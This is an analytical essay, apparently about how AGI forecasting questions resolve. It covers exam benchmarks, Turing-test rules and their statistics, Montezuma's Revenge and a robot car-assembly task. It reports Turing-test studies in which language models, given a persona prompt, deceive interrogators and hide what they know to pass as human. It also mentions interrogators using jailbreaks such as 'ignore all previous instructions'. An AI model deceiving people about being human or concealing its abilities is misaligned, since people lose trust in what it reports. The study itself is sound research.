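Once every good model scores near the top of a benchmark, developers have little reason to report it. In *Forecasting AGI*, Ånestrand (2025) found that most of the best models had no score on MMLU or APPS. To judge how close OpenAI's o3 was to the APPS threshold, he had to use its score on a different coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4 had scored about 22% on both benchmarks, and o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so he guessed that o3 would exceed 50% on APPS. The guess is sensible, but a resolver couldn't use it to settle a question.

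The results tables in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* fit the same pattern. The strongest model listed under APPS is GPT-4, while the SWE-bench entries include OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. None of the four tests is in the top ten of *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks by how well they separate models, how far they are from saturation and how widely developers use them. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder set of questions, ranks first.

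MMLU fell out of favour because it had become easy, but researchers seem to have moved on from APPS to other coding benchmarks while the best published interview-level score was still far below 90%. The APPS condition could therefore stay unresolved for years after AI has become capable of meeting it.

Anyone with access to a current model can fill in a missing score on MMLU or APPS by downloading the benchmark and running it. WinoGrande is slightly harder to test because outsiders have answers only to the validation questions. But a late test may give the wrong date, because the company may have withdrawn the first system that would have qualified before anyone tested it.

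### Are exams good conditions?

Exams still appeal to question writers because anyone can read the questions, marking costs almost nothing, and people who disagree about machine intelligence can agree that a score of 87.5% misses a 90% threshold. Most of the disputes above are over a few percentage points or a few months, which are smaller gaps than in most arguments about AGI.

The main objection is that a system can pass an exam without having the ability the exam was meant to test. This happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. People use common sense to work this out, and the designers assumed that a machine would have to do the same. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them in February 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow type of sentence. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped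 to build the challenge, concluded that AI had defeated it without acquiring reliable common sense.

A defender of the Metaculus questions could argue that they use exams only to exclude systems, so a pass proves little but a system that fails school mathematics can't be AGI. This argument is plausible for the SAT but much less so for MMLU and APPS. Ordinary people scored 34.5% on MMLU, and most people couldn't attempt APPS, so most humans would lack general intelligence if it required passing those exams.

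A forecasting question about Winograd schemas would have given the wrong date for machine common sense, even if it had resolved perfectly. Models passed the exam in 2019, but Kocijan and colleagues could still find common sense missing in 2022. Models have since become far better at everyday reasoning, but this doesn't make the 2019 pass an accurate date for the ability.

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, uniform questions can test common sense. They suggest giving up clear-cut marking and using free-form answers about long documents, or having someone probe the system interactively. The second suggestion resembles the Turing test, which Levesque designed his schemas to replace because its results were hard to judge.

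## Turing tests as conditions

Turing tests are hard to judge partly because there are many versions. In the game that Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He did not specify who should judge or how much they should know about machines. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) points out that the numbers people most often attach to the test, five minutes and 70%, belong to a prediction, separate from the test, about how well interrogators would do around the year 2000. The popular rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges comes from inverting the 70% figure.

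### Four tests under one name

Anyone who bases a forecast or bet on a Turing test must choose its length, judges, medium, instructions and pass mark. The weak AGI question takes these from the Loebner Prize, while Metaculus' general AI question specifies some of its own. In July 2022 Matthew Barnett, who wrote the general AI question, added a separate question about the Turing test alone, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), and recommended it as a clearer definition of AGI than an earlier one.

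The oldest use of a Turing test as a condition is in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil says a computer will pass the test by 2029, and Kapor says none will. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, to be paid to a charity the winner chooses.

| | Loebner silver standard (weak question) | General AI question | Barnett's later question | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
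|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 minutes with a machine and a person together | Two hours | At least two hours without a break | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | "Reasonably well informed" | No expertise specified | Experts on AI and how it fails | Three people chosen by a committee |
| Medium | Text | Text, images and audio files | Any that allows natural language | Text |
| Instructions | Expose the machine | Ask interesting and difficult questions | Judges try to unmask the AI, and the human participants try to prove they are human | Left to the committee |
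| Pass mark | Fool half the judges | "Reliably pass", with no number | Half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the people | Fool two of three judges, and rank level with or above two of the three people |

Barnett's version has the most demanding judges but a fairly lenient pass mark. Suppose five people and one AI take part, and each judge names the candidate most likely to be the machine. To avoid being named, the AI only has to seem more human than the least convincing of the five people. A judge who guesses at random will name the AI one time in six, but the AI still passes if half the judges name it. The AI can therefore pass even when experts spot it three times as often as they would by guessing.

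Under Kurzweil's rules, each judge gives a separate verdict on each of the four candidates, so a credulous judge could call them all human. The ranking guards against this, because a machine that every judge called human but ranked last would still fail. The rules don't require judges to know anything about AI, although Kurzweil said in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that a valid test needs a judge who is fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do. The rules do exclude judges whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, even through "the use of an external computer". On a strict reading, that could exclude anyone who works with a chatbot every day, though these people probably know best how chatbots fail.

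### A condition that names a dead contest

Hugh Loebner, who launched his prize in 1990, offered a small award each year for the most humanlike program and $25,000 for the first one that judges couldn't tell from a person in text. Nobody ever won the $25,000. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 finals, in which four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes per round over four rounds. A program had to fool half of the judges to win silver. In 2019 the organisers dropped the human competitors and let members of the public chat with programs they knew to be programs, and by 2020 the contest had ended.

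The weak AGI question opened in January 2020, sixteen months after the last contest of the kind it refers to, so its resolvers have always had to reconstruct the standard from old web pages and transcripts. Metaculus administrators did this after forecasters asked what the condition meant. They noted that Loebner judges had tested the programs with Winograd schemas, and concluded that the silver standard means an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", not judges with little or no knowledge of the field.

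This is a sensible reading, but the contest's history would support others, because its judges and time limits changed over the years. The 2013 panel was four professors, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, while the 2014 panel included the television presenter James May. Judges had five minutes in 2003, at least 20 from 2004 to 2007, five again in 2008 and 2009, and 25 from 2010. A forecaster who looked up a different year could reasonably have expected a much easier test.

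While a contest is running, its organizers also appoint the judges, run the test and publish the verdict. Once it shuts down, they are no longer there to apply the standard in a question that names the contest. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. In a copy from December 2024, the question had closed but had not been resolved.

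The administrators' interpretation matters a good deal because the best-known evidence that AI has passed a Turing test comes from tests whose judges were not especially well informed.

### Five minutes with a stranger

Jones and Bergen ran a three-party test close to Turing's in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer follow-up.

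The interrogator saw a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and could exchange messages of up to 300 characters with both. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which was human. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The machines delayed their replies by a time that depended on message length, so that interrogators couldn't identify them by their speed. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

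Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to enter a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Both prompts included recent news and some facts that the human participants would know, such as what the study paid. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt.

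The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine over the person, including in the 15-minute follow-up. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
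| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 73% of games, which is clearly worse than chance. They weren't simply guessing, since they took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of games. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators pick whichever witness better fits their idea of how humans and machines behave, and the persona, a slangy, diffident teenager, fits their idea of a human better than many real people do. The real people might have done as well if they had been told to play the same part.

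The interrogators didn't press very hard, and they earned nothing extra for being right. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

### Longer tests and other judges

Five minutes is far short of two hours, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit and didn't let anyone stop early. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The 205 participants exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation and still couldn't identify either model more often than chance. Tripling the time seems to have helped them very little, though GPT-5's 59% can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 73% because both the model and the time limit had changed.

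Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no time limit in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting a less common language to expose it, and let the model write its own role prompt. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. But each participant was answering another judge's questions at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions. A condition that specifies two hours but no number of questions could allow a test with equally few.

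Thirty-six verdicts also leave much uncertainty. Judges who are right 60% of the time would still have about a 20% chance of getting 17 or fewer of the 33 decided verdicts right.

Wellyanto and colleagues used judges who knew the person being imitated. A language model with access to ten years of a researcher's private messages posed as that researcher in chats of up to ten minutes with 20 friends and colleagues. When the real researcher also took part, 13 of the 20 judges chose correctly. When the model competed instead against a friend imitating the researcher, judges picked the model in seven of ten rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

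Speech may still be harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged whether spoken dialogues involved a machine, and were right about 73% of the time overall and 84% when one speaker was a machine. The general AI question allows recorded audio instead of live conversation, which gives a system more time to prepare a reply, but passing a text-only test doesn't meet its condition.

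In none of these experiments did AI experts test a machine for two hours. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work. So AI has passed the short test with lay judges, and may well be able to pass the silver standard, but nobody has shown that it can pass the stricter versions.

### What a pass mark means with four judges

Small panels give unreliable results even when everyone agrees on the rules. Suppose a machine imitates people so well that each judge who compares it with a person can only guess which is which. Four judges can then return 16 equally likely sets of verdicts. The machine fools nobody in one of them and exactly one judge in four. The silver standard requires it to fool at least two, so a perfect imitator would fail in 5 of the 16 cases, or 31% of the time.

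ELIZA fooled 23% of Jones and Bergen's interrogators. If four such judges decide independently, its chance of fooling at least two is

1 − 0.77⁴ − 4 × 0.23 × 0.77³ ≈ 0.23

A chatbot from the 1960s would therefore reach the silver mark in nearly one in four contests. Lowering the mark to 30% of judges would not change this on a four-judge panel, because reaching it would still take two judges.

With 100 judges, ELIZA would have practically no chance of fooling half of them. The perfect imitator's chance would be about 54%, and adding more judges would bring it closer to 50%, because a perfect imitator is expected to fool half the judges. If the pass mark were 30% with 100 judges, the perfect imitator would almost always pass and ELIZA would pass about 6% of the time. But a machine that judges identify in two cases out of three would also pass.

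Researchers usually say that a machine passes if judges do not do significantly better than chance, rather than setting a fixed pass mark. This works with hundreds of games and a control such as ELIZA, but it is much too generous with only a few judges. If four judges all guess at random, the chance that all four are right is 1 in 16, or about 6%. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, so a machine would pass even if it fooled none of the four.

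Kurzweil's rules have a similar weakness. They require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. In a session of three trials, a machine with a 60% chance of passing each one has a 94% chance of passing at least one, a 65% chance of passing at least two and a 22% chance of passing all three. The committee would have to choose the threshold, preferably before anyone knows the results.

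### Is an opponent the hardest condition?

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argued that an adversarial judge makes a test harder because the judge can keep questioning the machine about any weak point, whereas an exam can't change in response to the answers. The post cited personal experience of an online guessing game with two-minute chats, in which even an unpractised judge could usually tell a machine from a person.

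Players in general did less well. Wellyanto and colleagues cite results from more than 1.5 million players, who recognised a machine only 60% of the time. Still, Jones and Bergen's data partly support the argument. Their most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried "jailbreaks", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators did either, so the tests that AI has passed were not very adversarial in practice, though they were designed to be. Judges told to use such tactics would probably catch more machines.

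General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough to make someone a good judge. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. In the Finnish test, the judges who relied on language, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen found that questions aimed at the known limits of language models worked better, but the advantage is uncertain because there were only 24 such exchanges.

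Developers can adapt too. If a trick exposes a model, they can train the next one to resist it, leaving judges who rely on that trick overconfident. The argument is most convincing when judges can practise on the system they will face and learn after each round whether they were right, but none of the four versions requires this.

### Passing by hiding what it can do

A machine can also fail a Turing test by answering too well. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner contest's annual award in 2018, gave the example of a judge who asks for the population of Norway. "No idea" would sound more human than the exact figure, although it is neither intelligent nor useful. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found the same pattern, since verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test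 increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and Jones calls it "a game about lying" for the models.

A Turing test used as a condition for AGI could reject a system that outperforms every judge at every kind of work but can't convincingly pretend to be worse. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of experienced forecasters, raised a related worry that AI could cause a catastrophe before it met the forecast's definition of AGI.

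The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, so a developer who wanted to pass could presumably hide the model's surplus knowledge with a page of instructions. That makes a wrongful failure less likely, but it also means that a resolver who uses the test as a proxy for general intelligence is partly measuring how well somebody wrote the prompt. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities under both prompts, yet it failed with one and beat the humans with the other.

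Two hours of questioning by experts would reduce the influence of the prompt. The persona that explains away ignorance in a five-minute test would have to stay consistent for much longer, and a judge could ask the supposed student to learn something new and then use it. The longer tests are better proxies in that respect, provided someone runs them.

### Who would run one?

AI companies have little reason to run Turing tests. They sell assistants that openly identify themselves as AI, and showing that a product can deceive experts for two hours would be awkward publicity. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge centre for AI research, the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

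A long Turing test is less expensive than it might seem. Under Kurzweil's rules, one trial takes 24 hours of judges' time and 18 hours from the three human candidates, so a session of three trials takes 126 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $12,600, which is less than the stake. University researchers have already run shorter tests without a company's help, and a longer one mainly needs experts willing to give their time.

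Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test exists, whether or not it has taken one. This means nobody has to organise a test, but if none is held, the market's resolver must judge how the AI would have done.

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet is the only one of the four that provides for a test to be held. Any committee member can call an early session by raising the money, and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, is to hold a final one in 2029. This may partly explain why forecasters are more confident that an AI will pass this test. In October 2025 the forecast on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85%. The median date for Barnett's long, informed test was 10 May 2029, which implies only a little over 50% by the same deadline. Different people answered the two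 questions, though, and the long test also requires expert judges. On Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves on the foundation's own announcement, stood at 60% in July 2025.

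## Video-game and robot-assembly tasks as conditions

Besides its exams and Turing test, each Metaculus question includes a practical task. The weak AGI question requires a system to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and the general AI question requires it to assemble a large model car. These tasks seem to leave less room for argument than a conversation does, because it is easy to check whether the player entered a room or the car fits together. However, the weak question didn't resolve even after a general-purpose model got further in the game in September 2026 than the condition seems to need.

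### Why the game was hard

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid of 24 rooms, avoiding skulls and collecting keys that open doors. The system must learn the game from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play", which is fewer than 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames a second.

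Montezuma's Revenge became famous among researchers in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. The game gives points very rarely. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder before reaching the first key and the first points. Until then, the program receives no reward to indicate whether its actions were useful.

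Random trial and error hardly ever gets that far. If the route took only 12 correct decisions, with six possible moves at each, a program choosing at random would complete it about once in two billion attempts (6¹²). DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned many other Atari games well, still scored zero after 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play.

### Programs built for Atari games

Researchers had largely overcome this problem by 2020, though not within 100 hours. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) gave their program an extra reward for reaching situations it hadn't seen before, either in the current game or in its whole history. The program learned 32 styles of play, from very exploratory to purely point-seeking, and a separate controller chose among them based on which was scoring highest. Agent57 was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57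 games in a widely used Atari collection.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames of practice, which would take a person more than 47 years of continuous play. The same table gives results for a successor, MEME, after 200 million frames, which is still nine times the weak question's limit.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued in *First return, then explore* that earlier programs lost track of how to get back to promising places, or strayed on the way. Their program, Go-Explore, developed at Uber's AI laboratory, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, tries random actions from there and adds any new situations to the archive. In the main version, it returns by reloading a saved state of the simulator. A second stage then trains a player to follow the best routes reliably, even when the game occasionally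 repeats an earlier action instead of the chosen one.

Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human. When its designers also programmed it to track the room number, the explorer's position, the level and the keys, it averaged 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. It still wouldn't satisfy the weak question, because it reloads saved positions, which a player with standard controls can't do. It would also fail the unified-system rule, because it can't take a mathematics exam.

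Progress on the score then stopped. The first version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had already averaged 43,763 without the extra information. In *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), Metaculus asked what the best such score would be in February 2023. The forecasters' median was 1.08 million, about 25 times the actual answer of 43,791, which was unchanged since 2020. The forecast was probably too high because researchers who had beaten the human score saw little reason to keep working on the game.

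### Attempts by general-purpose models

Language models learn in training that keys open doors and skulls are dangerous, so they don't need the game's points to work out what to try. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, showed OpenAI's GPT-4o four recent frames at a time and asked which action to take. The model identified the key as the goal, but it mistimed its jumps and scored zero.

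This was a very bare test, since the model had no notes and no instructions about the game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a more generous 2025 test of Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a computer. The tester built a simplified platform game with shapes that Operator could see more easily. Operator worked out several of the game's features but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving upward. It won after the tester told it to keep pressing "up".

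The tester concluded that AI had met the Montezuma's Revenge condition "per its original intention". That seems too generous, because the condition requires a system to learn from the screen, and Operator needed a person to describe what was on it.

So Ethan Mollick had good reason in February 2026 to list Montezuma's Revenge as the weak question's only unmet condition. Some traders on Manifold had made the same point earlier, and one wrote that no system had solved the game "to this degree".

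General-purpose models then improved quickly at long games. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and that the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. However, Pokémon players can take as long as they like to choose each action, while Montezuma's Revenge requires them to react in real time to hazards such as moving skulls.

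In September 2026 Joey Krug ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* covers OpenAI's claim that this model is AGI. Ecoffet and colleagues describe reaching the end of level 3 as "completely solving" the game. A model that also writes essays and software had therefore done something that, six years earlier, required a program designed for hard exploration games.

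*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) found that general-purpose models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and that some repeated the same actions in a loop as their record of the game grew longer. Programs trained on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. These findings are little evidence against Krug's result, because the benchmark's 20 games, most of which give points often, don't include Montezuma's Revenge, and its OpenAI models were from the earlier GPT-5.4 family.

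### Does the clock stop while the model thinks?

Large models are too slow to play most Atari games at normal speed. In one game that Fu and colleagues describe, an enemy shot hits the player about a fifth of a second after it appears. They therefore paused the game while waiting for a model's response. The model that Krug used also finished the puzzle game Portal with pauses. The run took almost 24 hours, with only about two hours of active play, according to the technology site tbreak.

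Whether pausing is allowed depends on the phrase "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". It could refer to the game time the system experiences, to wall-clock time, or to play in which the game never stops. These readings can produce very different limits. In the Portal run, the model made 3,336 tool calls, with roughly 24 seconds of thinking for each. At that pace, a model playing Montezuma's Revenge and choosing one second of actions at a time, the most that Fu and colleagues allowed, would think for about 24 seconds per second of play.

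| Reading of "100 hours" | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Game time only | 100 hours of play, spread over about 104 days |
| Time on the wall, with pauses | About 4 hours of play |
| No pauses | 100 hours of play, but with about 24 seconds between choices, which is too slow to dodge a moving skull |

At the Portal run's price of about 17 cents a call, using the full 100 hours of game time would cost around $62,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but trivial for an AI company.

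The first reading, a limit on frames, is the most natural. Researchers in 2020 ran many copies of a game at once, much faster than normal, then converted the frames into hours of play to compare programs with people. "The equivalent of" fits that practice, and a limit on frames measures how quickly a system learns from experience. The strictest reading has some support, because "real-time" should mean something and a person playing on an Atari can't stop the game to consider the next jump. But a 100-hour limit would be an odd way to test reflexes.

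Reloading saved positions is harder to defend than pausing because it changes what the player can do as well as how long the player can think. An Atari joystick also has no control for reloading.

### What a model already knows

A language model was probably trained on walkthroughs of a game from 1984, and may be able to describe the layout of the pyramid before it starts playing. One could object that such a model hasn't learned the game in 100 hours, since it learned much of it during training. The weak question used to limit the number of SAT exams in the training data, but it never set a similar limit for Atari guides.

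A strict rule against prior knowledge would also conflict with the rest of the question. The same system has to hold a humanlike conversation and interpret Winograd sentences, and the only systems known to do this well have trained on huge amounts of human writing, some of it about Atari games. Rejecting every such system would make the four conditions almost impossible to meet together, which can't be what the question's author intended.

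The objection still has some merit, because prior knowledge removes the difficulty that made the game a good test. Agent57 had to discover that keys matter, whereas GPT-4o knew this at once and failed for a different reason. In 2025 the game therefore mainly tested seeing and timing, and allowing pauses makes timing matter less.

Evidence from other games is mixed on how much outside knowledge helps. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt, with access to reference material that included the game's source code. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested three other models in mazes designed so that outside knowledge would not help. The models succeeded in only 6 of 150 attempts and left 45 of the 50 mazes unsolved.

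GPT-6 Astra seems to depend much less on familiarity. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. If it can learn games nobody has described to it, it probably didn't succeed at Montezuma's Revenge just by remembering a walkthrough.

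A question writer could avoid the problem by requiring a type of game that was absent from the system's training, as Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* does. Somebody then has to establish what the training data contained, which outsiders can rarely do. For Montezuma's Revenge, an easier check would be to rearrange the rooms and redraw the objects, then see whether the model can still navigate the game.

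### Who counts the rooms?

The weak question's criterion is based on rooms visited, while almost every published result is a score or a level. Agent57's success meant only that it had scored more than 4,753 points. Finishing level 3 is much more impressive, but a player may be able to finish a level without entering every room. It's also unclear whether a room missed on level 1 and visited on level 2 would count.

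These gaps are easy to fill. The emulator tracks the current room, so a log or a full video would show which rooms the explorer had entered and how many frames that took. But nobody is responsible for collecting this evidence. A run published by an individual would have to qualify as a direct demonstration, unless the system's developers vouched for it.

Metaculus still listed the weak question as open on 26 October 2026, despite Krug's run. Its forecasters' median date was almost a year after the run, so most of them evidently didn't expect the site to accept it retroactively. They may have thought the run met the game condition but doubted that GPT-6 Astra had met the others, since Mollick had credited those to three older models. If administrators eventually accept the run, the question could resolve to September 2026, and anyone who had moved their forecast to 2027 would lose points.

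An Atari milestone has been settled by informal judgement before. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, judged in its 2020 post *Atari early* that a new result was "probably" enough to meet the milestone. But a later table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives no date of achievement for what appears to be the same milestone. Such a disagreement has little effect in a survey, but it would decide forecasters' scores on Metaculus.

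The related Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes instead of 100 hours. In November 2025 its forecasters expected an AI to manage this by April 2026. The shorter limit makes prior knowledge even more valuable, because a system learning the rules by trial and error would have only 108,000 frames.

### The model Ferrari

The general AI question replaces the game with a robot-assembly task. According to the text copied by Longterm Wiki, the system must have "general robotic capabilities" of the kind needed to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, "or the equivalent". The text links to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells such kits.

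Several phrases make the condition easier to meet than it first appears. The system works "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so its developers can connect it to somebody else's robot arms. The instructions only have to be "human-readable", which presumably allows a typed version as well as the printed guide. One successful demonstration, or a "sufficiently similar" one, is enough. But the system must work "autonomously", which rules out a person steering the arms by remote control or stepping in to free a jammed part.

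Building the car requires many different skills in sequence. The system has to match a drawing to one of many similar parts and work out which way round it goes. It has to pick up a screw a few millimetres long, line it up with its hole and stop turning before the plastic cracks. It also has to notice when a panel doesn't sit flush, find the earlier step that caused the problem and undo the work back to that point.

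The last of these skills matters most, because small errors accumulate. Suppose the kit takes 300 steps and the robot gets each one right 99.1% of the time. If any mistake ruins the car, the robot finishes only about 7% of its attempts (0.991³⁰⁰). If it can notice and repair nine mistakes out of ten, it finishes about 76%. Because one demonstration is enough, its developers could also keep trying until it succeeds. Even without repairs, 34 attempts would give them a 90% chance of at least one finished car. Meeting the condition therefore shows that a system can assemble the model, but not that it can do so reliably.

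### How close robots have come

The 99.1% in that example is a real success rate for a different task, folding laundry. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that robots from the start-up Sunday, running its ACT-2 model, completed 778 folds across nine types of garment at that rate. They did best with shorts and T-shirts and worse with blouses, though still above 90%. Sunday trained a large general model, then tuned it on a small amount of data from its own robots, including examples of recovering from mistakes. The company says the improvements carry over to homes the robots haven't seen.

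Folding clothes is a useful comparison with assembly because cloth is difficult to handle and the robot has to adapt to each garment. But folding requires less precision, since a sleeve can be a centimetre out of place, while a screw that is off by a millimetre doesn't go in. Each garment is also a short, separate task, so an error in one shirt doesn't affect the next.

Clark also describes a result that is closer to the general question in a different respect. Anthropic tested whether its language models could operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks alone, and people working with it needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one in under ten minutes. The task it failed was returning a ball to its starting point, which people had also found hard. Anthropic credited general scaling and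 said it had made no concerted effort to improve the models' robotics skills.

This is the arrangement the condition describes, a general-purpose system that someone equips with a suitable body. When one Manifold trader suggested simply connecting ChatGPT to a robot, another replied that a language model wouldn't understand why a movement had failed, and that slight imprecision ruins a physical action, whereas a sentence can vary in many ways and still be right. Claude's results partly answer these doubts, since they suggest that models can now learn enough from a robot's failures to direct it. They don't show that a model can place a small screw, the task where the worry about precision applies most.

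Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so a shortage of machines isn't the obstacle. According to the same paper, humanoids that help to assemble other robots will matter only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable machines. Lego is perhaps the closest everyday equivalent to the model car, and the forecasts in Asterisk's table put a robot that can assemble any Lego set in 2026. A resolver might not accept Lego as "the equivalent", though, because the bricks snap together without screws.

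### Does general intelligence need hands?

People who would leave the robot task out regard intelligence as the ability to work things out. A completely paralysed person can be a brilliant engineer, and being unable to hold a screwdriver doesn't make her less intelligent. Alan Turing had his interrogators exchange written messages partly to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. On this view, success at a robot task depends mostly on motors, sensors and the price of good mechanical hands. People who hold it would already count a system that could do all the world's research, law and accounting as AGI, and would think it absurd to wait until it could also build a toy car.

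People who would keep the robot-assembly task see handling objects as a large part of what human intelligence is for. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make machines play board games well than to give them a small child's perception and movement. Catching a slipping part or feeling that a screw is cross-threaded takes great skill, which people overlook because everyone has it. Much paid work is physical, so a system that can't do any of it is clearly not fully general. A physical task is also harder to pass by memorising answers, which has been a problem with written exams.

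The paralysed engineer is a good argument against requiring a body, but the general question doesn't quite require one. It provides the system with a body and tests whether the system can use it. An engineer who could direct someone else through the whole assembly, part by part, is a harder case. She clearly understands the car, but a system with the same ability would fail because the text requires the system to do the assembly itself.

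| System | Outcome under the current wording |
|---|---|
| Can't control any robot | Fails, however well it does everything else |
| Tells a person which part to fit next | Fails, because a person does the assembly |
| Builds the car in a realistic simulation | Depends on whether a resolver finds this "sufficiently similar" |
| Operates borrowed robot arms | Passes if it completes the car |

The dispute matters most when deciding whether simulated assembly counts. A resolver who thinks the task is meant to test planning and spatial reasoning could accept a simulated car, so a system that has never operated in the physical world could satisfy the general question. Progress in software alone would not be enough for a resolver who thinks the task is meant to test physical skill. A statement from the developers could replace the demonstration, but it would hardly be credible if their system had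 never moved a robot.

Other question writers have removed the robot-assembly task. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks, and Hadshar gives the text of its question on "advanced AI". The question keeps the two-hour Turing test, the questions across many fields and the APPS programming problems, but its fourth condition is learning Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours, so software alone can satisfy it. The median date was 2046 among the tournament's experts and 2060 among its superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions. Krug's run came 20 years before the experts' median date, although it bears on only one of the four conditions.

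## Markets that resolve on an announcement or a personal judgement

An announcement market pays out if a company says it has achieved AGI, whatever its system can do, so the resolver only has to check what the company said instead of testing the system. Even this can be hard to settle. In September 2026, OpenAI's president told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived, but he left them to decide for themselves.

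### Three sets of rules

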